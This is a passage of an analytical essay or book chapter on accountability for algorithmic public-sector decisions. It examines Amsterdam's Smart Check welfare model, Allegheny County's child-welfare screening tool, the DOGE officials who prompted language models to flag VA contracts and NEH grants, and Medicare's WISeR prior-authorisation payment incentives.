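The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports gives more detail and publishes its data, so its account of the model's performance is more convincing. But the city may be right that the evidence of bias was weak. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and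 80 men, it would have wrongly flagged about 22 per cent more women than men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The same percentage gap among twice as many wrongful flags would be much less likely to arise by chance.

The rise in investigations is easier to explain. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people on welfare, so a score learned from the training cases overstates the risk among people on welfare. If half of the training cases and 7 per cent of new applications needed investigation, and the two sets were otherwise alike, an application that scored 0.56 would have only about a 9 per cent chance of needing it. Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the threshold was too low, and points out that the city could have raised it.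 That would have reduced wrongful flags, but not necessarily the gaps between groups.

Those gaps are harder to explain, even though the city had chosen a readable model, as some critics of opaque systems recommend. An official could see how much each input added to a score, but not how those inputs would be distributed among the women and men who applied in the summer of 2023, or whose applications would be in order. The city still had to compare the model's flags with the results of investigations to find out how the model treated different groups. The model's complexity is therefore a poor excuse for failing to foresee the pilot's results, although being able to read the model was not enough to predict them.

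### The welfare recipients' objection

Smart Check's most persistent critics wanted the project stopped rather than given a better constraint. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, first heard about the project in late 2021. After two more meetings, it told the city in March 2022 to stop. It objected to the lack of democratic control and to using age as a sign of possible fraud. It also called it "disproportionate" to process so much personal data when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

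The city responded by removing age and some other variables. This addressed the complaint about age discrimination but not the objection to the project as a whole. A constraint on wrongful flags can spread the burden of suspicion equally among groups, but it would not have resolved the council's doubt that the city should impose this burden on every applicant.

The city's best reply was that caseworkers already investigated applicants, often for no reason, and that a good model would lead to fewer investigations. The council's figure of 3 per cent also covered only fraud, whereas the city wanted to find innocent mistakes that could lead to debt. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the model reducing the number of investigations, which rose in the pilot.

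The council also thought that the city was working on the wrong problem. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, and other advocates pointed to benefits that lag behind the cost of living and to the city's distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such a system could use much of the same data for a very different objective and might do more to keep vulnerable people out of debt, but it would cost the city money instead of saving it.

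Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was too much emotion about the benefit system. That emotion came from a scandal a few years earlier, when the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. But the council's argument about proportionality does not depend on emotion, and the city could have answered it with figures.

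### Responsibility before the pilot

The city took far more care than the vendor of the American cost score. It tested the model on past applications before using it on anyone, and compared it with caseworkers. It also consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It is therefore hard to accuse the officials of indifference to the people they might harm.

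The city remained responsible despite the approvals, and its officials made avoidable mistakes. They knew that problem cases made up a far larger share of their training data than of ordinary applications, so they had reason to doubt the threshold. They also knew that the correction for nationality had been shown to work only on past applications. A pilot was a sensible way to test it on new ones, but they had reason to treat the correction as unproven until the pilot showed that it worked.

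The officials also made a political choice without asking the elected city council. No single fairness measure is correct, so somebody had to decide which kind of inequality mattered most and which groups to protect. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. She felt that the officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. With a vote, the council could have decided whether to run the pilot at all, and its members would have had to defend the choice to voters, although the model would have been no more accurate.

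### Responsibility during the pilot, and the decision to stop

A live pilot is an experiment on people who did not volunteer, so the city owed applicants a design likely to produce an answer. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check, which would have left the city with no current caseworker decisions to compare with the model's. The Pulitzer Center's article, however, describes a person reviewing the same applications. The city could have randomly assigned half of the applications to the model and half to caseworkers, then compared the results.

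The city also needed about 3,000 applicants of each sex, nearly four times as many as it had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap like the one between 98 women and 80 men by the usual statistical standard. De Koning wanted about another year to test and refine the model, which might have been roughly long enough. But the city could have gathered much of this evidence by repeating its earlier test, in which flags had no consequences for applicants.

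Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. According to openresearch.amsterdam, he stopped it because the city could not be certain that it had prevented unintended discrimination. No system could meet that condition if it is taken literally, and neither could the caseworkers. The city would have done better to decide before the pilot how large a gap it would tolerate and how many applications it needed to measure that gap.

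Stopping was still the right decision, because the model had not proved worth the risk. De Zwart made this argument to the city in early November, alongside his warning about automated discrimination. If Smart Check had greatly reduced needless investigations, further testing might have been justified despite an uncertain difference between women and men. Since it increased them, the city had little reason to keep exposing applicants to it.

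### Responsibility after the pilot

The city went back to its caseworkers, whose mistakes had fallen more heavily on women and Dutch citizens, as the pilot's did. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objects that going back was also a decision, and that the old process is biased too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold machines to a higher standard than officials. One answer is that it is safer to replace a caseworker's judgement once the city knows the replacement is better. This justifies keeping the caseworkers for now, but it doesn't justify leaving their mistakes uncorrected.

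Since the bias test in 2022, officials can no longer say that they do not know whom their caseworkers wrongly suspect, as they perhaps could before. The city could act on the test's findings without an algorithm, for example by reviewing a sample of its caseworkers' flags each year and publishing the results by group. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by 2025 it had postponed it several times.

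The city also owes the public an accurate record. In its Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, the city lists Smart Check as out of use but still states that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the old process and is better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. It based those claims on tests done before the pilot. The Participation Council, which might have asked for a correction, ceased to exist in 2024.

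## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County: the worker between the score and the decision

Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone calls the county to report concern about a child, the tool gives the screener a risk score, and the screener decides whether to send an investigator. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges physical or sexual abuse. The score therefore matters only for the other reports, about four in five, which concern problems such as neglect, truancy and parents' drug use (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2024). The department wants staff to miss fewer children at risk, investigate fewer families needlessly and decide more consistently.

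### What the tool predicts

According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), the tool estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years. The county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. Removal is a proxy for harm, as cost was for illness in the American care programme. Removal also depends partly on the county's own actions, since it normally follows an investigation.

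The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again after the county had declined to investigate, and screeners saw whichever score was higher. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* why they dropped repeat reports from the second version, which replaced the first in late 2018. A high score could simply reflect frequent calls prompted by a custody dispute. Black children were also more over-represented in reports than at any later stage, so a model that predicted reports tended to reproduce that imbalance. The repeat-report score also added nothing to the removal score when the developers checked both against hospital records of injuries.

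The developers accepted that a model trained on removals might predict the county's behaviour rather than danger to children, so they also compared the new scores with hospital records. The odds of a later medical visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high for children in high-risk reports as for other children. The ratio was 1.41 for Black children and 1.89 for non-Black children. The score therefore reflects more than the county's behaviour, but it predicts injuries less well among Black children.

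### From a probability to a default

The model calculates a probability for each child, which the county converts into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5 per cent of the children in the developers' test data, which came from reports made between 2010 and 2014. A child who scores 20 has a probability that would have been in the top 5 per cent of that group. Even so, fewer than half of the children with the top score are later removed from home.

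The county then gives the whole household the highest score of any child in it. Scores of 18 to 20 can trigger an investigation by default, and about 15 per cent of children in the test data had such a score. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a household with three children would have a 39 per cent chance of including at least one child with such a score (1 − 0.85³). Siblings' scores are probably similar, which would lower that chance, but Vaithianathan and colleagues still put 24 per cent of all reports in the high-risk group.

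The table shows the rules that the county described in 2024.

| Group | Highest score and ages | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 | A "high-risk" label | Investigate |
| Low risk | 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or over | A "low-risk" label | Do not investigate |
| Neither | Everything else | A score from 1 to 20 | None |

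Supervisors may override either default. Under the 2019 rules, they had to justify in writing any decision not to investigate a high-risk family. At that time, the low-risk group included only households that scored 10 or less and had no child under 12, about 4 per cent of reports. The county later widened the group to the limits in the table. Changing these limits does not require changing the model.

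### Design choices as policy

In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Marissa Gerchick and colleagues audited the tool for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation. The county gave them training data, the model's weights and three months of records from live use. They argue that the developers made policy through choices they treated as technical. For example, the developers called one threshold for selecting inputs "rather arbitrary", although it could determine whether a history of mental health treatment counted against a family.

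The household score is a clearer example. In the audit's hypothetical example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18, and the report concerns the five-year-old. The county could show the screener all three scores, or only the five-year-old's. Under its actual rule, the family is labelled high risk because of the teenager's score. One defence of the rule is that staff have to assess every child in the household anyway. But when the auditors applied it to the county's data, it labelled 33 per cent of Black households high risk, compared with 20 per cent of others. Differences in the number of children did not explain the gap. When the auditors scored children individually, the two groups had similar shares at almost every score.

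The auditors also retrained the model without some of its inputs. One set of inputs recorded whether anyone in the household had ever been on juvenile probation, which was true in 27 per cent of reports about Black households and 9 per cent of the rest. The developers had judged models by comparing pairs of children, one later removed from home and one not, and counting how often the removed child scored higher. The model ranked 739 out of 1,000 such pairs correctly with the probation data and 737 without it. Leaving out mental health records, or every input about whether someone had "ever" been in a given system, also changed the result by fewer than ten pairs in 1,000.

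This is not conclusive, because an average over all pairs could hide a larger loss of accuracy among the highest scores, where the default applies. The developers had considered accuracy in the high-risk group separately when they chose the model. Still, anyone who wants to keep the probation data now needs to show that it improves accuracy among the highest scores.

The county did not respond to two requests for comment before the audit appeared. In its 2024 summary of research, it does not name the audit but defends the tool, saying it has improved decisions and reduced racial gaps. In an earlier response to an ethical review, Allegheny County DHS (2019) agreed with the reviewers that failing to use the most accurate prediction would raise ethical problems. That is a reason to prefer a good model to unaided guesswork, but it does little to justify any particular input when a model without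 that input is almost as accurate.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

For part of the tool's first year and a half, a software fault recorded some details of families' histories as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to find out whether staff noticed. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

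Staff did respond to the tool. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among reports that should have received the high-risk default.

Screeners also caught many scoring errors. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they referred for investigation almost 60 per cent of the families whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15 per cent of those in the second. This is evidence that the screeners' suspicions were sound, because the county says investigators never see the score.

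Staff were worse at protecting families from scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all families whom the screen marked for investigation by default, and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. Some of the families marked by mistake may have needed investigating for reasons the model did not consider. But if most wrongly marked families are still investigated, the county cannot rely on supervisors' power to override the software instead of fixing it.

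De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why staff did as well as they did. Staff could still look up the records that the software had misread, and they had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. Newer staff may rely on it more. The study also measures success mainly by whether staff acted on the score the tool should have shown them. It shows that staff could spot faulty data, which is easier than spotting a poorly chosen prediction target.

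### Staff decisions and racial gaps

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of staff decisions with those the score alone would have produced, and drew on interviews with screeners. The score alone would have led to a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and White children investigated, which staff reduced to 9. The county later sent the researchers corrected data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the main results held.

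Staff apparently did this without trying to equalise the rates. According to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one worker thought a prison term from ten years ago was irrelevant to a child's situation today and checked old records only for signs of drug abuse. The audit found county jail records in 65 per cent of reports about Black households and 40 per cent of reports about other households, so giving less weight to old jail records would narrow the gap.

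The county, however, credits the tool with reducing racial gaps. Rittenhouse (2026) finds that the tool narrowed the gaps between Black and White children in investigations and removals. In a 2023 version of that study, the gap in investigation rates among the highest-scoring reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The county has called this study independent, but Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, who co-wrote the 2023 version, helped to build the tool. A Stanford team commissioned by the county estimated that the overall gap in investigations shrank by 32 per cent, but that reduction was not statistically significant.

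These findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compare staff who have the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse compares staff before and after the tool arrived. Staff and tool together may produce smaller gaps than either would separately. If so, the county cannot use the smaller gaps to defend the score by itself, and critics cannot assume that abandoning the score would shrink the gaps further.

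Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills studied a similar tool in a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, which they later described in *Better Together?* (2025). They found that staff who saw the scores were less likely than their colleagues to investigate families rated high risk and more likely to investigate those rated low risk. Even so, the racial gap in investigations halved. An agency therefore cannot predict the effect of a score by assuming that staff will follow it.

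### The tool in 2026

The county still uses the tool, now in at least its third version. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department was looking into it. One concern is that some of the mental health conditions in its data count as disabilities under federal law. The audit found pairs of people whose inputs differed only in whether the alleged abuser had a mental health record, and those with such a record scored up to three points higher. PMC Intelligence Desk (2026), in *The Number That Knocks*, a self-published investigation hostile to such tools, says that a federal disability inquiry has been open since 2022 without public findings.

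The federal government is encouraging other agencies to try similar software. According to the same investigation, a $6 million programme offers child-welfare agencies up to ten grants for predictive tools, with the first awards due around the end of September 2026. It is less clear whether such tools keep children safer. In 2024, almost eight years after launching its tool, Allegheny County still listed evaluating the tool's effect on child safety as a future task.

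### The moral crumple zone

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because a light on the control panel showed only that a signal to close it had been sent. The operators took much of the blame.

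Suppose a supervisor in Allegheny County overrides a high-risk default and the child is later badly hurt. An inquiry would probably start with the written justification she had to file for the override. If she had let the default stand and the family had gone through a needless investigation, she would have had nothing to justify. This requirement makes it safer for her to investigate, whatever she thinks of the family. By imposing it, the county has in effect raised the weight that supervisors give to missing a child at risk, relative to investigating a family needlessly.

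Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed the county's call screeners. Some felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They did not know which data it used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different details to find out. The second version was a simple model, a weighted sum of 126 inputs, and the developers had published the list of inputs in 2019. It was opaque to the screeners mainly because nobody had explained it to them properly. The county says it has since planned better training.

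The idea of a crumple zone only partly describes these supervisors' position, because they have real control. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed 61 per cent of the defaults to investigate between December 2016 and November 2018, and so rejected the rest. A supervisor can be at fault for ignoring a caller's clear account of danger or for approving a default without reading the report.

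The worker cannot be at fault for the household rule, the choice of removal as the target or the use of juvenile probation records, because she cannot change them. The county's managers and the developers are the objective-setters for those choices. The county is right that staff keep their discretion, but that does not justify letting a teenager's score determine how the county responds to a report about a five-year-old. In the cases where the county presses staff hardest to investigate, they see a label without a number, so a supervisor lacks information needed to question the default.

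### When the overseer has different values

Discretion is valuable in Allegheny County because staff have information the model lacks. They hear the caller, and can ask whether a parent has since stopped drinking or a grandmother has moved in. They also have to consider more than the risk of removal, such as whether the county has just investigated the same family. A screener may therefore have a good reason not to act on a score even if they trust it completely as a prediction.

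Before the tool, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. This is the county's main evidence against relying on staff discretion alone. But these risk levels come from the kind of prediction the county is defending, so a disagreement between staff and the model doesn't prove that staff were wrong.

Reviewers' discretion can also defeat a good objective. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish the people who choose an algorithm to serve some public aim from the people who review its recommendations one by one. If the reviewers may change any recommendation, the people who chose the algorithm have no control over which aim the system serves. Limiting the number of changes may not restore that control. In an experiment on a standard dataset,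 a reviewer who could alter only a few recommendations still had a large effect on the overall result.

An example using the audit's percentages shows how this can happen. Suppose the tool labels 330 of 1,000 Black households and 200 of 1,000 other households high risk, a gap of 13 percentage points. Supervisors then override 65 of these defaults, about 3 per cent of the 2,000 decisions. If all 65 families are Black, the gap after overrides halves to 6.5 points; if none are, it grows to 19.5. An annual count of overrides would be the same in both cases.

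Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that an institution could choose the algorithm that would perform best if reviewers made the most damaging changes they could. That seems too pessimistic for Allegheny County, where staff appear to have made the results fairer. Their other suggestion, that the institution should explain its aims to the reviewers, is more useful. Managers sometimes withhold information instead. For *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, Veale (2017) interviewed 27 people who worked on public-sector models in five countries. One tax agency told its auditors what the model predicted but not which inputs mattered, in case they investigated according to their own idea of the model instead of its results. This may protect the objective, but it also makes it less fair for an agency to blame its reviewers for missing a mistake.

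It is hard to tell from a single override whether someone is correcting the model or replacing its objective with their own. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores. When they disagreed with an extreme one, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and had too little information about the family's circumstances. They seldom changed their decisions to match the score, but they did not object to such tools in principle. Their complaint about the weight given to the past resembles the one that helped Allegheny's staff narrow the racial gap, but a caseworker could equally use it to dismiss a warning they would rather not believe.

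Allegheny County plans to tell screeners when their overrides have improved or weakened performance. If it measures performance by how well decisions match later removals, staff will learn to pursue the model's target even when they have good reason not to. The county would do better to record the reasons for overrides and look for patterns. If many screeners disregard old jail records, managers should decide whether those records belong in the model. The audit suggests that removing them would reduce accuracy only slightly. At present, how much a parent's distant past counts may depend on which screener takes the call, although the county introduced the tool partly to make such decisions consistent.

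## US federal spending reviews: objectives given in a prompt or a payment contract

Allegheny County's developers trained their model on the county's own records for a single task. Officials can instead use a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, which a company has already trained to produce text on almost any subject. They tell it what to look for by writing a *prompt*, an instruction in ordinary language. In 2025 US officials used prompts to identify veterans' health contracts and humanities grants that the government might cancel. A payment contract can also give a system an objective, as in a Medicare trial that began in January 2026.

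### The contracts marked "munchable"

On 26 February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts to review. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the administration had created to cut spending, had the job of sorting them. He had no experience of health care or government. He started on 17 March and finished a first version of his code the next day, using AI to help write it. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged, and interviewed Lavingia.

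His program sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice. The first pass extracted details such as the contract's number and value. The second classified the contract as "munchable" or not, "munchable" being Lavingia's word for a contract the VA could do without. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. According to ProPublica, OpenAI's models can accept more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one the VA already had under contract.

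The prompt instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. Its opening lines, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, also protected computer systems that directly supported care. The table gives three of the prompt's criteria.

| Criterion in the prompt | What it left open | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spare direct patient care | Whether this includes services that care depends on | The model marked several internet contracts as munchable |
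| Flag work that VA staff could easily do | Whether the VA had the staff | The model flagged more than 500 contracts for this reason |
| Flag work related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) | What DEI means | The model flagged very few, probably because the opening pages of a contract rarely mention it |

The second criterion had a flaw that no language model could have corrected. Many of these contracts were dispensable only if the VA could hire people to take over the work, and Lavingia knew and acknowledged that it could not. The VA had a hiring freeze, and the administration wanted to cut about 80,000 of the department's nearly 500,000 jobs.

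Some of the tool's mistakes had simpler causes. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Public databases contained the right figures, and Lavingia says VA staff later corrected the errors. A newer model might have avoided these errors, but it would still have lacked a definition of "direct patient care."

In another case the model found none of the relevant details and marked the contract as munchable for lack of evidence of clinical support. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. Somebody has to decide what a tool should do with an unclear contract, and that decision sets how heavily cancelling a useful contract counts relative to keeping a wasteful one. Philadelphia's probation department expressed its ratio between errors as a number. Lavingia's prompt contained no such number,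 but ProPublica found that the only clarifications responding to past errors dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought he had probably added one passage because a DOGE colleague found an earlier version not aggressive enough.

### What officials did with the list

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. VA officials have said they cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen cancelled contracts that the tool had flagged. One paid to maintain a gene sequencer used to develop cancer treatments. This overlap does not show that the tool caused the cancellations, because officials might have chosen the same contracts without it. The department has not given Congress the details needed to determine whether it did.

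Lavingia says he gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that no contract was canceled without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But many people at the department said they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. It is unclear whether the same limits applied to his list.

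Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations, ProPublica reported. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the department's refusal to answer questions left no reason to trust its checks. The request and Amey's doubts are reasons to investigate, but they don't show that the reviews were careless.

If the reviews were as thorough as the VA says, the tool mainly determined which contracts staff had to defend first. Lavingia is still answerable for the wording that put those contracts on the list. His warning not to follow the code blindly is a partial defence, and a better one if he gave it to the people who received the list. The managers who used the list are answerable for relying on a tool that one person had built in a day. The 30-day deadline helps to explain the haste, but whoever set it is answerable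 for that choice.

Lavingia also published the code in late March, which few of the people in the earlier cases did. According to his blog, he had Elon Musk's approval. Contractors wrote to ask how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them. Outsiders could use the published prompt to criticise the objective, but contractors could not learn from it who had made the final decision or whether the flag had influenced it.

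### One question about 1,162 grants

Court records give a much fuller account of a similar exercise at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 people and organisations lost NEH grants worth over $100 million in total. The federal judge in their case ruled the cancellations unlawful, drawing on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

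NEH staff had already rated grants by how far they involved DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology", which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, then looked for more grants to cancel among those staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, counts 1,162 descriptions in the spreadsheet of results (ACLS (2026)).

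The words "at all" set almost the lowest possible threshold. Fox did not define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT returned yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also returned yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, on the grounds that recognising their contributions fitted DEI principles. It returned no for a project in which veterans and residents of West Texas would discuss war literature, on the grounds that the project "focuses on veterans".

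McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is possible, but the ruling cites no test of it. The question itself explains many of the answers, since most research about people relates in some way to diversity. Fox could have checked how much ethnicity affected the answer by deleting the words "Chinese American" from the veterans' description and asking again.

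The prompt also conflicted with the agency's legal purpose. Congress had told the NEH to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture, including the cultures of minority and tribal communities. Unlike cost in the American care programme, which was a poor proxy for a goal that everyone accepted, the prompt expressed the president's goal fairly well. But it marked for cancellation much of the work that Congress had told the agency to fund, so a more accurate model would have made the conflict worse.

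ChatGPT's answers may not have determined whether most grants were cancelled. Fox had also searched the descriptions for terms such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and some recipients lost grants that nobody had marked as DEI. The final lists named about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 grants awarded under President Biden were kept. Officials would therefore probably have cancelled many grants whatever ChatGPT answered, and in those cases its answers gave them a reason for doing so.

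### Who decided, and who could find out

By law, the agency's chair has authority over NEH grants. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, received the explanations without knowing that ChatGPT had written them. On 1 April he told Fox that projects with no DEI component should keep their funding, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation. DOGE staff then sent the cancellation notices under McDonald's name.

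McDonald later testified that he had made the final decisions, and the government took the same position. McMahon found that the evidence allowed only one conclusion, that DOGE had decided. McDonald is answerable for letting DOGE use his name, but he could not explain why some grants survived and others did not. He resembles the supervisors in Elish's moral crumple zone, but he had less control than they do.

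The government had argued that it was lawfully carrying out the president's priorities and cutting waste. McMahon found that it had violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. She also rejected any attempt to treat ChatGPT as an independent actor. Fox had copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the spreadsheets behind the final list, and the classifications became the government's own once it adopted them. According to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), the court ordered the agency to restore the grants and barred the government from spending the money elsewhere.

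The ruling settles the government's liability, not any individual's moral blame, but Fox's testimony is relevant to both. He said he had done nothing to prevent ChatGPT from discriminating by race. Asked about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black Americans in 1873, he agreed that it counted as DEI because it focused on a single race. Even if he did not know how ChatGPT would interpret his question, he could not plead ignorance of its answer, because he had it in front of him and still endorsed it.

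The people who lost grants could not have learned any of this from their notices. One version said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. When the grant holders sued, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which revealed the use of AI. It handed over about 3,700 more after the judge ordered a fuller record. The objective was a single sentence that anyone could have understood at once, but it stayed hidden until the lawsuit exposed it.

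### Responsibility for a sentence

In Hilbert's five layers, the objective comes first and the user's request comes fourth. With a general-purpose model, the request contains most of what matters to the person affected. OpenAI did not train its models to cancel grants, and its training objective is almost no help in predicting which grants ChatGPT would select. The company may still be answerable for how readily its models give confident answers to vague questions, but it did not choose what officials asked and could not have known what they would do with the answers.

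The user has more control over a prompt than a hospital had over the American cost score. Lavingia could change a definition in a minute, and he decided how much of each contract to include, within the model's limits. He had less control over how the model would interpret a phrase he left vague. The model might interpret the same phrase differently in two similar contracts, and a vendor's update could change its answers even if the prompt stayed the same.

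This uncertainty is a weak excuse because a user can reduce it with little work. VA contract specialists could have checked a random sample of 200 flagged contracts. If 30 per cent of those flags were wrong, the share of wrong flags among all flagged contracts would very probably lie between 24 and 36 per cent. At 20 minutes per contract, two people could have finished the check in under two weeks. Lavingia could also have run the prompt with two reasonable definitions of "direct patient care" and counted how many contracts changed category. If hundreds did, their classification depended on the definition, and somebody with authority over patient care should have chosen it.

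Reading the model's explanations would have been an even quicker check. They may not describe how the model reached its answers, but they can reveal a misunderstanding. The explanation for one internet contract was that the service was several layers removed from clinical care and that VA staff could probably provide it. A hospital manager who read a few dozen such explanations would have seen that the prompt led the model to classify essential services as waste.

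Tests of this kind show whether a model does what its user meant but not whether the user was entitled to ask for it. A lawyer who knew the NEH's statute, or a humanities specialist, would have been better placed than an engineer to judge Fox's question.

### Payment as an objective

A prompt at least states the objective in words. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in which the payment terms set part of the objective. The trial is due to run for six years in six states. Private firms use AI to help with *prior authorisation*, which means checking whether Medicare will cover a treatment before it is given. The trial applies to a limited list of treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including some skin substitutes for wounds and keyhole surgery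 for arthritic knees.

CMS pays each firm a share of the spending its reviews avert and adjusts the payment for its performance on quality measures. The firms must apply Medicare's existing coverage rules. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request, so software may not refuse one on its own. A doctor can resubmit a refused request.

To see how payment can act as an objective, suppose that a treatment costs $8,000 and the firm keeps 15 per cent of averted spending. These figures are invented. A refusal that stands earns the firm $1,200, and an approval earns it nothing. After paying the clinician and allowing for refusals that doctors later get reversed, the firm might expect to make $600 from each refusal. Let p be the chance that the patient was entitled to the treatment, and L the penalty the firm can expect if it wrongly refuses, taking into account how likely CMS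 is to notice. Refusing is then profitable when p × L is less than $600, or

p < 600/L.

| Expected penalty for a wrong refusal | Refusing is profitable if the chance that the patient qualifies is |
|---|---|
| $500 | Anything up to 100% |
| $800 | Below 75% |
| $1,200 | Below 50% |
| $6,000 | Below 10% |

The penalty works like the cost ratio in Philadelphia, except that nobody has to enter it into the software. The firm's engineers may honestly train a model to predict whether a request meets Medicare's rules. A manager then decides how doubtful a request must be to go to a clinician instead of being approved immediately. If two versions of the model are equally accurate, the firm will probably earn more from the one that approves fewer requests, and a manager who compares revenue will tend to keep that version. After several such choices, the system may favour refusals, even though its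 code contains no reference to money and no one intended to refuse valid requests.

The clinician's review is a safeguard because it applies to the error that directly harms patients. But the clinician works for a firm that profits from refusals, and sees the cases the firm's software has singled out. Like a supervisor in Allegheny County, the clinician may also find it easier to agree with the software than to overrule it.

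The best argument for paying firms this way is that the existing system is biased toward treatment. Doctors usually earn money by providing it, and a reviewer who received a flat fee per request would have little financial reason to look for waste. This justifies giving somebody an incentive to question unnecessary treatment, but not an incentive to refuse requests whether or not the refusals are right. CMS could instead pay firms for correct decisions, as judged by independent auditors who check a random sample of approvals and refusals.

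The payment terms give firms an incentive to refuse, but they are not evidence that any firm has wrongly refused a patient. The share of refusals that doctors succeed in reversing would be useful evidence, but it would miss patients who give up after the first refusal. Auditors would therefore need to examine unchallenged refusals, which are also the cases where a wrong refusal is most likely to count as a saving.

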